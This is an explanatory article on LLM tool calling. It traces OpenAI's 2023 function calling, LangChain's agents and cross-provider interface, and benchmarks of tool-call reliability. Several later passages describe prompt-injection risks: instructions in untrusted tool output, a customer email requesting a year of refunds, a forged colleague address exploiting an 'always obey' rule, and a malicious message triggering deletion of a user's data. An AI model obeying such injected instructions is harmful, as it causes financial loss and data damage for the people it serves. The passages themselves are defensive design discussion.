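# Harrison Chase on tool calling and a standard interface across model providers

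## What is tool calling, and what did OpenAI's June 2023 release change?

Tool calling connects a language model to other software. A developer describes one or more tools to the model, giving the name, purpose and arguments of each function or service. When a request needs a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format, and a separate program decides whether to run it. OpenAI added tool calling to its API in June 2023 under the name "function calling", and its current developer guide, *Function calling*, treats the two terms as synonyms.

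Harrison Chase is the co-founder and CEO of LangChain, a company whose open-source library helps developers build applications on language models. He studied statistics and computer science at Harvard, then worked on machine learning at Kensho, a fintech company, and at Robust Intelligence, which tests machine-learning models. LangChain started as a side project. In Latent Space's *The Point of LangChain* (2023), a podcast interview, Chase recalled seeing common patterns in what people at meetups were building with language models in the late summer of 2022. He turned some of those patterns into a library and announced it on Twitter on 24 October 2022.

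### Acting through text

A language model takes in text and produces text. The current temperature in Boston isn't in its training data, and the model can't look it up on its own. Chase opened an October 2023 talk, available as AI Engineer's *Building Context-Aware Reasoning Applications with LangChain and LangSmith*, by saying that models by themselves have no information about current events, can't run the code they write and don't retain earlier conversations. Another program has to fetch the temperature, and it must work out from the model's text which function to run and with what input.

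LangChain took its first solution from a research paper. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a model alternate between thoughts, written in ordinary language, and actions, which are short commands such as search[entity]. A program runs each search against Wikipedia and adds the result to the text as an "observation", and the model continues until it writes finish[answer]. The main experiments involved no extra training. The researchers put a few worked examples, written by hand, before the question and relied on PaLM-540B, a large Google model, to continue in the same style.

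ReAct's scores were mixed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, it got 27.4% exactly right, compared with 25.7% for actions without thoughts and 29.4% for thoughts without actions. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for actions alone and 56.3% for thoughts alone. The case for giving a model access to the outside world is clearer in the errors. The researchers labelled a sample of HotpotQA failures by hand and attributed 56% of the thoughts-only failures, and none of ReAct's, to invented facts or reasoning.

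LangChain made this pattern into general-purpose code. According to LangChain's *Structured Tools* (2023), an unsigned company post, the model early on generated two strings, the name of a tool and an input for it. The prompt specified a labelled line for each. In a run shown in Pinecone's *LangChain Agents*, the user asks for the value of (4.5*2.1)^2.2, and the model writes "Action: Calculator" followed by "Action Input:" and the expression. Code called an output parser extracts the tool name and input from the model's text. LangChain then runs the calculator and appends the answer after the word "Observation".

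For a weather tool, good output would look like this:

```
Thought: I need the current weather in Boston.
Action: get_current_weather
Action Input: Boston, MA
```

The parser in LangChain's code was essentially a search pattern. It looked for "Action" and a colon, took what followed as the tool's name, then looked for "Action Input" and a colon and took the rest as the input. Now suppose that the model writes this instead:

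```
Thought: I need the current weather in Boston.
Action: get_current_weather(Boston, MA)
```

Any programmer can see what to run, but the parser raises an error because the second label is missing, and the weather is never looked up. The parser also raised an error if the model wrote a valid action and a final answer in the same output.

Such failures occurred in practice. One LangChain contributor fixed a case in which a line break near the labels made the parser reject output that looked valid. The thread *Langchain* on OpenAI's community forum describes a script for Spotify queries that failed about half the time because the model wrote that it had finished and had the information the user wanted, but left out the labels. Deepak S V (2023), in *Improving Resilience of MRKL Agent*, a code change of 22 May 2023, reported that gpt-3.5-turbo in particular tended to skip the format. (An agent,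 in Chase's usage, is a system in which the model decides what the application does next; MRKL was LangChain's name for one type.) The change sent the model a message stating which label was missing, so that it could try again. This rescues some runs, but each retry requires another model call.

Chase's lecture *Agents* (2023) was published on 25 May, three weeks before OpenAI's release. Its summary lists parsing tool calls among the challenges of building agents. Models return raw strings, but other programs need something more regular. JSON, a standard text format for labelled data, is easier to parse than prose. Output parsers could hold the parsing logic and retry after mistakes.

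### Structured tools, May 2023

Even when the parser worked, a single string was an awkward way to pass more than one value. If a weather function needed a place and a temperature unit, the model would have to write something like "Boston, MA, celsius", and the tool's code would have to infer which comma separates the place from the unit.

LangChain removed that limit on 2 May 2023 with what it called structured tools, which accept any number of arguments of any type. Besides a name and a description, each structured tool has a schema, a machine-readable list of its arguments and their data types. The model uses the schema to fill in the arguments, and LangChain can check them against it before the tool runs.

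This was not conceptually difficult, but LangChain said it hadn't done it in 2022 because the models weren't good enough. They struggled to produce even a tool name and one string, and asking them to fill in a complex schema would have been "a fool's errand". By the spring of 2023, text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 had raised the minimum ability that developers could count on.

The change was limited because LangChain still described the format in a prompt and extracted the arguments with a parser. Six of its existing agent types couldn't use tools with more than one argument unless a developer customised them, because their default prompts and parsers were designed for a single string.

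### OpenAI's release of 13 June 2023

Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced two models, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further) both models to detect when a user's input needs a function and to respond with JSON that matches the function's signature (the names and types of its arguments). Developers describe their functions in a new field of the request, and the response contains the model's call in a separate field from any ordinary text.

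OpenAI's example was a question about the weather in Boston. Chase worked through it in code in *OpenAI Function Calling*, a lesson from his 2023 online course.

1. The developer writes an ordinary function, get_current_weather. Chase's version returns fixed data; a real one would query a weather service.
2. The developer writes a schema for it. In the launch example, which Tencent Cloud reproduces, the function has a one-line description and two arguments. The first, "location", is a string holding a city and state, and it is required. The second, "unit", is optional and must be either "celsius" or "fahrenheit".
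3. The application sends the model the schema together with the user's question, "What's the weather like in Boston?"
4. The model returns no ordinary text. The response holds a function call with a name and arguments:

```
name:       get_current_weather
arguments:  {"location": "Boston, MA"}
```

5. The developer's code converts the arguments from a JSON string into data and runs the function with them. The result is 72 degrees Fahrenheit, sunny and windy.
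6. The application calls the model a second time. It sends the conversation so far plus the result, in a new type of message that marks it as the output of a function.
7. The model writes the final answer for the user: it is 72 degrees Fahrenheit in Boston, with sun and wind.

The model doesn't run anything itself. Chase stresses in the lesson that OpenAI doesn't call the function ("we still have to do that ourselves") and that the developer gets back only a name and some arguments. OpenAI's current guide, whose examples use GPT-6 Astra, divides the work the same way. This makes tool calling safer because the developer's program sits between the model's output and any effect on the world, and can block the action. In the announcement, OpenAI recommended that applications ask the user to confirm before sending an email, posting online or buying something. It also warned that text returned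 by an untrusted tool could carry instructions that lead the model into unintended actions.

The loop was not new. On the day of the release, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *OpenAI* (2023) that it was effectively ReAct, with models fine-tuned to carry it out. The fine-tuning was the real difference, and the ReAct paper had already hinted that it would help. When Yao and colleagues tested smaller versions of PaLM with prompts alone, ReAct did worst of the four methods they compared. After they fine-tuned those models on just 3,000 successful examples, it did best.

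Developers disagreed about how much the release mattered. In Latent Space's *Emergency Pod* (2023), a discussion recorded the same day, co-host swyx called it incremental. He said people had long used prompts to get JSON from models, and OpenAI had built this practice into its interface without making the output reliable. Riley Goodside, who worked at the data company Scale, pointed out that OpenAI had relied on training, which guarantees nothing, instead of using existing methods to force a model's output to follow a grammar. Willison thought the focus on JSON missed the point. He said most people who wanted reliable JSON wanted it for tool calling, and it had been hard to get a model to request the right function at the right moment through prompts.

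Willison seems closer to the truth about what changed for someone building an agent, but swyx and Goodside were right about the limits. Chase agrees with them on this in his lesson, where he says the model is trained to return JSON but the format is "not strictly enforced". So a program no longer had to search through prose for a label, but it still had to handle arguments that didn't parse.

### Chase's response

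Chase told Latent Space that LangChain added function calling the day OpenAI released it or the day after. His posts on X, which LunarCrush has copied, show that it was the same day. At 18:10 UTC on 13 June he announced an "Emergency OpenAI Functions Release", version 0.0.199 of the library, which supported functions in LangChain's wrapper for chat models and could convert existing LangChain tools into OpenAI functions. May's work probably made that conversion easy, since a structured tool already had a name, a description and a schema, almost exactly what OpenAI asked for. Chase ended the post by suggesting it was time for a new type of agent, and LangChain's *Commit Graph* (2023) shows that a contributor had added an example for an "OpenAI Function Agent" by 19 June.

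In the interview, Chase said that output parsers had been an underappreciated part of LangChain and that OpenAI's release of function calling had made them less important, as happened to a lot of things in such a fast-moving field. People using other companies' models still needed parsers, he said, and even OpenAI's users had some "annoying" parsing left to do, for instance when a response could be either text or a function call, or when the application needed just one value from the JSON.

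LangChain's releases that summer support the first qualification. On 23 July Chase announced support for function calling with Llama 2, Meta's open model, through a hosting service that copied OpenAI's approach. On 31 July he announced an agent for Anthropic's Claude that prompted the model to write its actions in XML, a tagged text format that Claude handled well. A developer who used both OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2023 therefore dealt with two quite different ways of getting an action out of a model. The advice has since become general. LangChain's *OUTPUT_PARSING_FAILURE*, a page of its current documentation, advises developers who hit a parsing error to consider tool calling or another structured technique that needs no output parser.

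### Two uses for the same feature

In October 2023 Chase taught a workshop at the AI Engineer Summit with Logan Kilpatrick, who then led developer relations at OpenAI, and Lance Martin, an engineer at LangChain. In *Function calling and tool usage with LangChain and OpenAI*, they name extracting structured data and tool use by agents as two big uses of function calling within LangChain.

The Boston example shows tool use, in which the model can make further calls until it has the information it needs. Extraction is a less obvious use, because there may be no function to run. In its announcement, OpenAI suggested defining a function called extract_people_data, whose arguments are a list of people with their names, birthdays and locations, and giving the model a Wikipedia article. The model returns the data as the arguments of a function call, and the developer can keep the data without running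 anything. Willison (2023) admitted that he hadn't appreciated how useful this could be until he saw Kyle McDonald's code, which extracted details from Los Angeles police news articles in this way without running any functions.

The two uses require different settings. An agent needs the default, which lets the model either call a function or answer in plain text. Extraction usually requires a result every time, so a developer can force the model to call a particular function. In his lesson, Chase showed the risk of forcing a call by sending the weather example a message that had nothing to do with weather. The model returned a well-formed call for San Francisco, California, both times he ran it, although the message named no place. The city probably came from the schema. In OpenAI's launch example, the description of the "location" argument gives "San Francisco, CA" as a sample value.

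## Why does Chase put tool calling at the centre of agents, and how reliable does it make them?

Chase's argument starts from his definition of an agent. In Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast interview *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, he said that an application becomes an agent when a language model decides its control flow, meaning which steps run and in what order. He compared this with a typical application for answering questions from documents, which always follows the same steps. The model writes a search query, the program retrieves documents and the model writes an answer. An agent might reply without searching, or search, read the results and search twice more.

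A model acts on its decisions by calling tools. Once a model is making the decisions, Chase said, "the main way that it decides what to do is through tool usage".

Chase's definition depends on whether the model makes decisions, though, not on whether it uses tools. A developer who forces a model to call extract_people_data on every document is using tool calling but has already made all the decisions, so this isn't an agent in Chase's sense. A router, where the model only picks which of two branches the application follows, is slightly agentic even if it uses no tools. Chase put routers at one end of a spectrum and fully autonomous agents at the other. When one of his interviewers, Pat Grady, said he had thought of agents more in terms of taking action, Chase replied that the big difficulty with taking action is deciding which action is right.

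### A database chain and a database agent

In his 2023 interview with Latent Space, Chase explained the difference with an application that answers questions from a database using SQL, the standard query language. LangChain's SQL chain looked up the relevant tables, had the model write a query, ran it and returned the result or a summary of it. Chase listed several ways for this to go wrong, and a fixed sequence has no step for dealing with any of them. The user might only have said "hi", leaving nothing to query. The chain might give the model the wrong tables. The query might contain a syntax error, or it might run and return something unexpected.

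LangChain's SQL agent had the same operations as separate tools, and the model chose the order. An agent like this can read the error message after a syntax error and write a new query, or go back and look at other tables after an odd result. Chase said the drawback is that agents are harder to control and more expensive, and he suggested stopping them from running forever and keeping a record of what they do.

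Chase advised developers to start with a chain, find the cases where it fails, and let the model make a decision at those points. If queries often return nothing relevant, for example, the developer can let the model try several queries and leave the rest of the chain unchanged. This seems to me like sensible engineering practice, because the developer gives up control only to fix failures that somebody has observed.

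 The advice works less well for open-ended tasks, where a developer can't list the likely failures in advance.

Chase still favoured the middle of the spectrum in 2024. He told Sequoia Capital that AutoGPT, a popular 2023 project that ran a model in a loop with few constraints, was too general for the specific jobs businesses wanted to automate. He also said LangChain saw fully autonomous agents "going off the rails a lot". Code can guarantee that one step always follows another, but a model may break that rule even when its prompt includes it.

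### Valid calls, right calls and successful actions

A tool call can fit its schema and still be the wrong call, and a right call can still fail when the tool runs. Suppose a shop owes a customer $18.00 for a broken mug, and the model outputs this:

```
name:       issue_refund
arguments:  {"order_id": "A1042", "amount": 180.00, "currency": "USD"}
```

The schema requires an order number, an amount and a currency code, and the call supplies all three in the correct types, so it's valid even though the amount is ten times too high. If the payment service then pays out $180, the action succeeds too, and the shop has lost $162. Even with the right amount, the refund could have failed because the payment service was down. A stricter schema, such as one that caps refunds at $100, would help a little, but a general cap isn't based on what this customer is owed.

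Chase made a similar distinction when Latent Space asked him about evaluation. If an application should output JSON, a developer can test whether Python's json.loads function will load it, without using a model. Testing whether an answer is factually accurate takes a known correct answer and often a second model to compare the two. Chase didn't fully trust the scores from such comparisons, so he used them to choose which ten or so outputs out of a hundred to read himself. Checking that output loads as JSON is an even weaker test than checking that it fits a schema, since a refund call with no amount would pass.

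### Schema compliance

Developers can now get valid tool calls almost every time. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports OpenAI's own test of complex schemas. The model gpt-4-0613, one of the two that function calling launched with, scored under 40%. After further training, a newer model, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, scored 93%, which OpenAI considered too low for developers to build on.

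OpenAI closed the gap with constrained decoding, the kind of method that Goodside had wanted in 2023. A model writes its output in small pieces called tokens, and normally any token can come next. OpenAI's software turns the schema into a grammar, works out after each token which tokens the grammar allows next, and sets the probability of all others to zero. For example, if the schema requires a field called "value" and the model has written "val", it can't write an opening brace next. With this constraint, the newer model scored 100%.

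That score measures only whether the output matches the schema. OpenAI warned that the values inside the JSON could still be wrong, and that an output could break the schema if the model refused the request or reached its length limit before finishing. At launch, the guarantee also didn't apply to parallel tool calls.

### Whether models make the right calls

LangChain's *Benchmarking Agent Tool Use* (2023), an unsigned company post, compares seven models on four sets of tasks. In the simplest set, the model had to type a word by calling a tool for each letter. Anyscale's version of the small model Mistral 7B, fine-tuned for function calling, wrote well-formed calls but struggled to make more than one or two in a row. When GPT-4 was given 26 tools, one for each letter, and asked to type "aaaa", it did so and then typed four more a's.

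GPT-4 did better on questions about three linked tables of people, places and foods, getting 19 out of 20 right. These questions needed some planning. To work out whether Alice needs an umbrella, for example, the agent has to look up her user ID, use it to find her location, and then get the weather there.

One set of arithmetic problems used tools designed to return unusual results. Asked to divide 131,778 by 2, GPT-4 called the division tool correctly and got back 32,944.5. It then answered 65,589, which is close to the ordinary answer of 65,889. The agent failed the task despite the correct call because the model ignored the tool's result.

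LangChain scored the final answer or final state, and also compared the order of tool calls with an ideal sequence. It concluded that function calling makes it easy to reach 100% schema correctness, but that this isn't enough to complete tasks correctly.

Examples in the prompt can make a model's tool calls more accurate. In one experiment in LangChain's *Few-shot prompting to improve tool-calling performance* (2024), models had to choose which collections of documents to search and with what arguments. A call counted as correct only if the tool and all its arguments were right. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 16% with no examples and 52% when the prompt included the three examples most similar to the question, chosen from 13 the team had written by hand.

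A second experiment also used the altered arithmetic and required both a correct final answer and all the expected calls. Claude 3 Haiku's score rose from 11% to 75% with three examples added as separate messages in the conversation. When the team pasted the examples into the instructions as one block of text, the Claude 3 models improved little or not at all. OpenAI's models gained much less from examples in either format. The tools were the same with and without examples, so Claude's large gains came from better use of the tools, not a better interface.

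LangChain's *Benchmarking Single Agent Performance* (2025) is closer to everyday work. The company tested an email assistant that it used internally on 30 scheduling tasks and 30 customer support tasks, running each task three times. To pass, the agent had to make the expected calls in the expected order and write a reply that another model judged to meet a set of criteria. In one task, a customer asks for three more deployments of a LangChain product, and the correct call sets the number of deployments to 4. A call that set it to 3 would fit the schema but leave the customer with the wrong number.

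With only the support tools and instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, each passed 83% of runs. Scores fell as the team added tools and instructions for unrelated jobs such as human resources. GPT-4o passed 2% of scheduling runs once it had seven areas of responsibility. Llama 3.3 70B passed no scheduling runs, even with only the scheduling tools and instructions, because it never called the tool that sends the email.

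These models are old now. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models, most of them newer, on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of the tasks, the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a value that contradicted what the model had probably learned in training. The other 250 tasks offered the same tools but didn't require them. The best model, Grok-4.3, called the expected tool and used its result in 86.33% of the tasks that needed one.

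GPT-4's mistake with the division has become fairly rare since 2023. Seventeen of the 19 models ignored a tool's result in fewer than 6% of the tasks that needed a tool. Skipping the tool was more common, and even Grok-4.3 did so 11.8% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B called tools in about 78% of the tasks that needed none. Soni measures whether the model makes the right call and uses the result. The tools were mock-ups, so the test is weak evidence of whether real actions succeed, and it doesn't include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

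Small differences between tool-calling scores deserve little weight. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 496 results from four widely used sets of tool-calling tests, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases, or 18.5%. One of the four, LiveMCPBench, uses a model to judge results, and the same setup scored anywhere from 57.9% to 76.8% over 23 evaluations.

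### Errors over many steps

An agent that is right most of the time on each step can still fail often over a whole task. If a task takes ten independent steps and each is right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%.

Steps in a real task depend on each other, because a wrong result early on becomes the input to later calls. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, measured this with chains of calls in which the right tool at each step depended on whether the previous number was odd or even. On six-step tasks, the small model Llama 3.1 8B made the right call 57% of the time when given a correct history, but only 18% of the time when it continued from its own earlier calls.

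Most of that drop comes from carrying a wrong number forward. When Noorain and colleagues rescored the calls against the number the model actually had, its accuracy after an error was only about 15% lower than before one. A larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, made no errors in 298 steps, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

Agents can also recover from bad calls, which the simple multiplication leaves out. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked whether each call in a run could execute, meaning that the tool existed, the arguments fit the schema, and any necessary earlier steps had happened. They ran GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calling. In one setup, the model wrote a plan and then followed it with no checks. It completed 94% of the tasks, but only 47% of the runs were free of calls that couldn't execute.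 At least 47% of runs must therefore have included a bad call and still reached the right result.

Their test covers schema fit and execution at each step, plus the final outcome. A call can execute and still be wrong, like the $180 refund. Recovering from an error also helps more in some tasks than in others. An agent can easily repeat a failed database search, but it can't take back an email, and recovering an overpaid refund means asking the customer to return the money.

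### Checking a call before it runs

The fixed format makes it easier to check a call before running it, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. The developer's program receives the tool's name and each argument in separate fields, so it can compare the refund with the price of the order, reject anything above a limit, or show the call to a member of staff. If the request came as a paragraph of prose, the program would first have to extract the amount, and would face the parsing problems of early 2023.

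In another setup tested by Rezaeian and colleagues, a model acting as verifier checked the plan in advance for missing tools, arguments that didn't fit, and unmet conditions, and sent it back for revision until it passed. With this check, the share of GPT-5.4's runs in which every call could be executed rose from 47% to 94% on the Berkeley tasks, and from 48% to 94% on ToolSandbox, a test in which calls change the state of a simulated environment. The check catches calls that can't run, but catching a call that would issue the wrong refund takes a rule about refunds or a person who knows the case.

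The documentation for LangChain 1.0 describes a way to bring in that person. The library's standard agent calls a model, runs the tools the model chooses, and finishes when the model makes no more tool calls. Developers can add their own code at each step of this loop and pause the agent for human approval before a sensitive action. The library saves the state of the conversation so the agent can continue after the pause.

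Approval also offers some protection against manipulation. When OpenAI warned about untrusted tool output in 2023, it advised developers to take information only from trusted tools. Developers can't easily follow that advice when building an email assistant, which has to read messages from strangers. A customer could email instructions to refund a whole year of payments, and the resulting call would fit the schema.

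The instructions in LangChain's 2025 test show how such a weakness can arise. The assistant had a tool that could give refunds, and its prompt included an instruction to always obey emails from one named colleague, even if this broke the other rules. Without another check, anyone who could forge the colleague's address could use this exemption. A person who reviewed the proposed refund would have a chance to stop it.

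Chase told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that keeping a person constantly involved limits how much work an agent can do, and that he expected agents to work alone and check in occasionally. He also acknowledged that giving agents more independence increases the risk that they go wrong. Requiring a person's approval only for calls to certain tools, such as one that issues refunds, is a reasonable compromise, and it's easy to set up because every call includes the tool's name.

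### Chase's three eras

By 2026 Chase had become more confident about letting a model run in a loop. In Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, his second interview on the same podcast, he divided the history of building on language models into three eras.

When LangChain began, models took in text and returned text, with no built-in tool calling, and developers mostly wrote single prompts or chains. Model companies then trained their models to call tools. The models became good enough to decide what to do at particular points, but developers still built the structure around those decisions, with set branches and a few loops. More recently, models have begun to run in a loop, choosing their own next step until the task is done. Chase said LangChain noticed this change around June or July 2025 in products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, although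 he wasn't sure exactly when models had become good enough to work this way.

This is a change from his position in 2024, when he told Sequoia Capital that models would get better at planning, but probably not enough to make a simple loop the best approach. In 2026 he said the loop had been the core idea of agents all along and that it now works. He credits better models and better harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies default tools and instructions, manages the model's context, and runs the loop.

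The model still acts by calling tools, but the tools have become more general. Chase told Sequoia Capital that anyone building an agent for long tasks should give it access to a file system. The agent can then store a large tool result in a file and look up only the parts it needs. Many agents can also write and run code.

General tools make some of the earlier checks harder. A refund tool has a separate field for the amount, which a program can compare with a limit. A tool that runs any command may have only one text field for the command, so the schema shows almost nothing about what the command will do. Developers have to restrict what the command can access or have someone read it.

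Chase doesn't consider these agents reliable enough to leave unsupervised. He said in 2026 that they lack "nine nines of reliability" and that their best uses are long tasks that produce a first draft for a person to review. A coding agent usually proposes a change that a programmer checks before it goes live, and a research agent writes a report that someone edits before it goes out. He also gave the example of Klarna, a payments company, where an agent can prepare a report on a customer support case that the automated first response failed to resolve, before a person takes over.

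## How does LangChain's 2024 interface make one tool definition work with different models?

By April 2024, at least eight providers offered tool calling. OpenAI was the first, and it renamed "function calling" to "tool calling" in November 2023. Google's Gemini followed in December, Mistral in February, Fireworks and Together in March, and Groq, Cohere and Anthropic in April.

Each provider had its own format for describing tools and returning calls. When LangChain announced a common interface in April 2024, it wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini had the three best-performing models but were incompatible with one another, and that users wanted an easier way to switch. The announcement is unsigned and a shorter notice credits only the LangChain Team, so the reasons they give for the interface are the company's rather than Chase's own words.

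### Two formats for the same call

LangChain's example question was "what's 5 raised to the 2.743". Suppose a developer gives the model a tool called exponentiate, which takes two numbers, x and y. OpenAI and Anthropic both expect a name, a description and a schema, but they put the schema under different keys:

```
OpenAI:
{"name": "exponentiate",
 "description": "Raise x to the power y.",
 "parameters": {schema for x and y}}

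Anthropic:
{"name": "exponentiate",
 "description": "Raise x to the power y.",
 "input_schema": {schema for x and y}}
```

Renaming a key is easy, but the responses differ more. LangChain's *How to do tool/function calling* sets out both formats, which look like this for the exponent question:

```
OpenAI:
{"tool_calls": [
  {"id": "id_value",
   "type": "function",
   "function": {"name": "exponentiate",
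                "arguments": '{"x": 5.0, "y": 2.743}'}}]}

Anthropic:
[{"type": "text", "text": "I should use a tool."},
 {"type": "tool_use",
  "id": "id_value",
  "name": "exponentiate",
  "input": {"x": 5.0, "y": 2.743}}]
```

The quotation marks around OpenAI's arguments show that they are a single string of JSON, which a program has to decode before it can read x or y. Anthropic returns the arguments already parsed, but in the same list as the model's ordinary text, so a program has to pick out the blocks of type "tool_use".

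Before April 2024, LangChain passed these formats on to the developer. LangChain's message object held the tool calls in one of two places, depending on the provider, and a developer who changed providers had to rewrite the code that extracted them.

### From a Python function to a tool call

The interface starts with bind_tools(), which tells a model what tools it has. Here is a simplified version of the exponent example, with one tool:

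```
@tool
def exponentiate(x: float, y: float):
    """Raise x to the power y."""
    return pow(x, y)

llm = ChatAnthropic(model="claude-3-sonnet-20240229", temperature=0)
llm_with_tools = llm.bind_tools([exponentiate])
```

LangChain takes the tool's name from the function's name, its description from the line in triple quotes, and the argument types from type hints such as "float". bind_tools() then writes the definition in the provider's format, with "input_schema" for Anthropic or "parameters" for OpenAI, and adds it to each request. It also accepts a definition already in OpenAI's format and converts it for Claude.

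In a July post, LangChain (2024) used a more complicated function, which takes a user number and a list of addresses, each with a street, city and state. Given a sentence that mentioned two old addresses in Boston and Houston, Claude 3 Sonnet returned the number 123 and both addresses, split into the right fields.

The next part of the interface is tool_calls, a list attached to the model's reply. For the exponent question, it contains this entry:

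```
{"name": "exponentiate",
 "args": {"y": 2.743, "x": 5.0},
 "id": "54c166b2-f81a-481a-9289-eea68fc84e4f"}
```

LangChain gets this entry from Claude's "tool_use" block. With an OpenAI model, it decodes the JSON string and fills in the same three fields. The identifier will differ, and x and y may come in either order, which doesn't matter because the arguments are named. The application runs the function and gets about 82.66.

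To use GPT-4 Turbo instead, the developer replaces the line that creates the model:

```
llm = ChatOpenAI(model="gpt-4-turbo", temperature=0)
```

To switch to an OpenAI model, the developer installs and imports LangChain's OpenAI package and supplies an OpenAI key. The function, the bind_tools() line and any code that reads tool_calls stay the same. *Models*, a page in LangChain's current documentation, shows a shorter version that also keeps the same import and only changes init_chat_model("claude-sonnet-4-6") to init_chat_model("gpt-6.1-sol").

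The providers' formats still differ. LangChain has a separate package for each major provider, and the package maintainers now do the translation that each application developer used to do. This does not ensure that a new model will make equally good tool calls.

### Identifiers and malformed calls

Each tool call has an identifier because a model can make several calls at once. In LangChain's guide, a model was asked for 3 * 12 and 11 + 49, and it returned one call to a multiplication tool and one to an addition tool. The application sent back 36 and 60, each with the identifier of its call, so the model could match each result to its question.

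Calls made together shouldn't depend on each other. In another example from the guide, the developer asked for 119 times 8 minus 20 and told the model to use tools for all the arithmetic. The model called a tool to multiply 119 by 8 and, in the same reply, another to add -20 to 952, which it had computed itself. Both calls were correctly formatted, but LangChain had to put a worked example in the prompt to make the model wait for the first result.

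Some calls aren't in a usable format. In the code change that introduced tool_calls, GitHub's *[core]: add tool calls message* (2024), LangChain tries to decode OpenAI's argument string as JSON. If that fails, it puts the call in another list, invalid_tool_calls, with the original string and an error message. An application can then ask the model to try again without searching the raw response for the fault.

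The 2024 code doesn't check the arguments against the tool's schema, so a call to `exponentiate` without `y` could still appear in `tool_calls` and fail only when the application tried to run the tool.

### Building an agent from the same parts

LangChain already had a function for building agents on OpenAI's tool-calling format, but it didn't work with Claude or Gemini. The third part of the 2024 interface, create_tool_calling_agent(), works with any model that supports bind_tools() and returns tool_calls. The developer passes it a model, a list of tools and a prompt. Another component, AgentExecutor, runs the agent loop.

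LangChain's demonstration used two calculations, 3 plus 5 raised to the 2.743 and 17.24 - 918.1241. The agent had tools for multiplying, raising to a power and adding. The loop had to return the power, 82.66, to the model before the model could call the addition tool to add 3 and get 85.66. There was no subtraction tool, but the model could get -900.88 by adding a negative number.

In its announcement, LangChain ran the same agent code with Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Switching models could require more than changing the model name, because the Gemini version needed one extra setting to convert the developer's instructions into a message from the user.

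### When there is no tool to run

LangChain had recently released with_structured_output() for extracting data. The developer supplies a schema, and for most models in 2024 LangChain passed it to bind_tools() as if it described a tool. The model "called" the tool, and LangChain returned the arguments as the result instead of running a function. In an example from the current documentation, the schema has fields for a film's title, year, director and rating. When asked about Inception, the model fills in 2010, Christopher Nolan and 8.8.

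LangChain recommends with_structured_output() for extraction, where the application always needs a result in one schema, and bind_tools() for agents, where the model may call one tool, several tools or none.

Developers can also use bind_tools() to force the model to call either a particular tool or any tool on the list. LangChain's current documentation warns that if the list lacks the tool a request needs, the forced call may change something, such as by closing a support ticket when the user only asked for its status. That is worse than the invented San Francisco weather query in Chase's 2023 lesson, which would have changed nothing.

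with_structured_output() no longer always relies on tool calling. With some providers, developers can choose a dedicated feature that enforces the schema, such as the one OpenAI introduced in 2024. They can also choose an older JSON mode, which produces valid JSON but requires them to describe the schema in the prompt.

### Arguments the model doesn't control

Some tools need a value that the model shouldn't choose. For example, an application might store each user's favourite pets, and the function that updates the list needs the pets and the user's ID. If the model supplies the ID, a mistake or a malicious message could change someone else's list.

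In July 2024, LangChain added a way to mark arguments like this. LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools* uses the pets example:

```
def update_favorite_pets(
    pets: List[str],
    user_id: Annotated[str, InjectedToolArg],
) -> None:
```

1. LangChain makes two schemas from the function. The full one lists both arguments, and the one it sends to the model lists only "pets".
2. The user writes that their favourite animals are cats and parrots, and the model returns a call with the arguments {"pets": ["cats", "parrots"]}.
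3. The application adds "user_id": "123" and runs the function. In a real application, the ID would normally come from the user's login.

In this example, the application overwrites anything already in the user_id field, so an ID that the model made up would have no effect.

The protection only limits whose data the tool can touch, so the tool can still do harm to the current user's data. The guide also defines a tool that deletes the list and takes the user's ID as its only argument. That ID is hidden from the model, but the model can still call the tool, so a malicious message could get the current user's list deleted.

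LangChain's *Tools* now recommends a more general method, a parameter called ToolRuntime, in place of several older ways of passing hidden values to tools. For example, when a customer asks a banking assistant for their balance, the model calls get_account_info with no arguments, and the function reads the customer's ID from data that the application supplied with the request.

Hiding the ID is still up to the developer. Another example on the same page makes user_id an ordinary argument, so the model's output determines whose record is looked up. That may be fine for an internal staff tool but would be a poor choice for the banking assistant.

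### Standard content blocks, 2025

By 2025, a model's response could contain much more than text and tool calls. OpenAI and Anthropic could return a model's reasoning, and both offered built-in tools, such as web search, that run on the provider's own servers. LangChain's *Standard message content* (2025) compares their responses to the question "When was LangChain created?", with reasoning and web search turned on:

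| Content | Anthropic | OpenAI | LangChain's standard format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | thinking | reasoning | reasoning |
| Search request | server_tool_use | web_search_call | web_search_call |
| Search results | web_search_tool_result | no separate block | web_search_result |
| Sources for the answer | citations | annotations | annotations |

LangChain's solution was a new property, content_blocks, which converts either response into the standard format. The original response stays available, and details that only one provider returns go in a field called "extras". LangChain had planned to support all major providers in version 1.0, released on 20 October 2025, but according to the release notes, only certain integrations supported the property at first, with others to follow.

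The new format helps more with reading responses than with writing requests. In the same example, the developer turns on Anthropic's search with a tool of type "web_search_20250305" and OpenAI's with "web_search_preview". A developer's own function needs only one definition, but a built-in tool still needs a different one for each provider. The provider also runs built-in tools itself, within a single turn, so the developer's program can't inspect and block a search as it could a refund.

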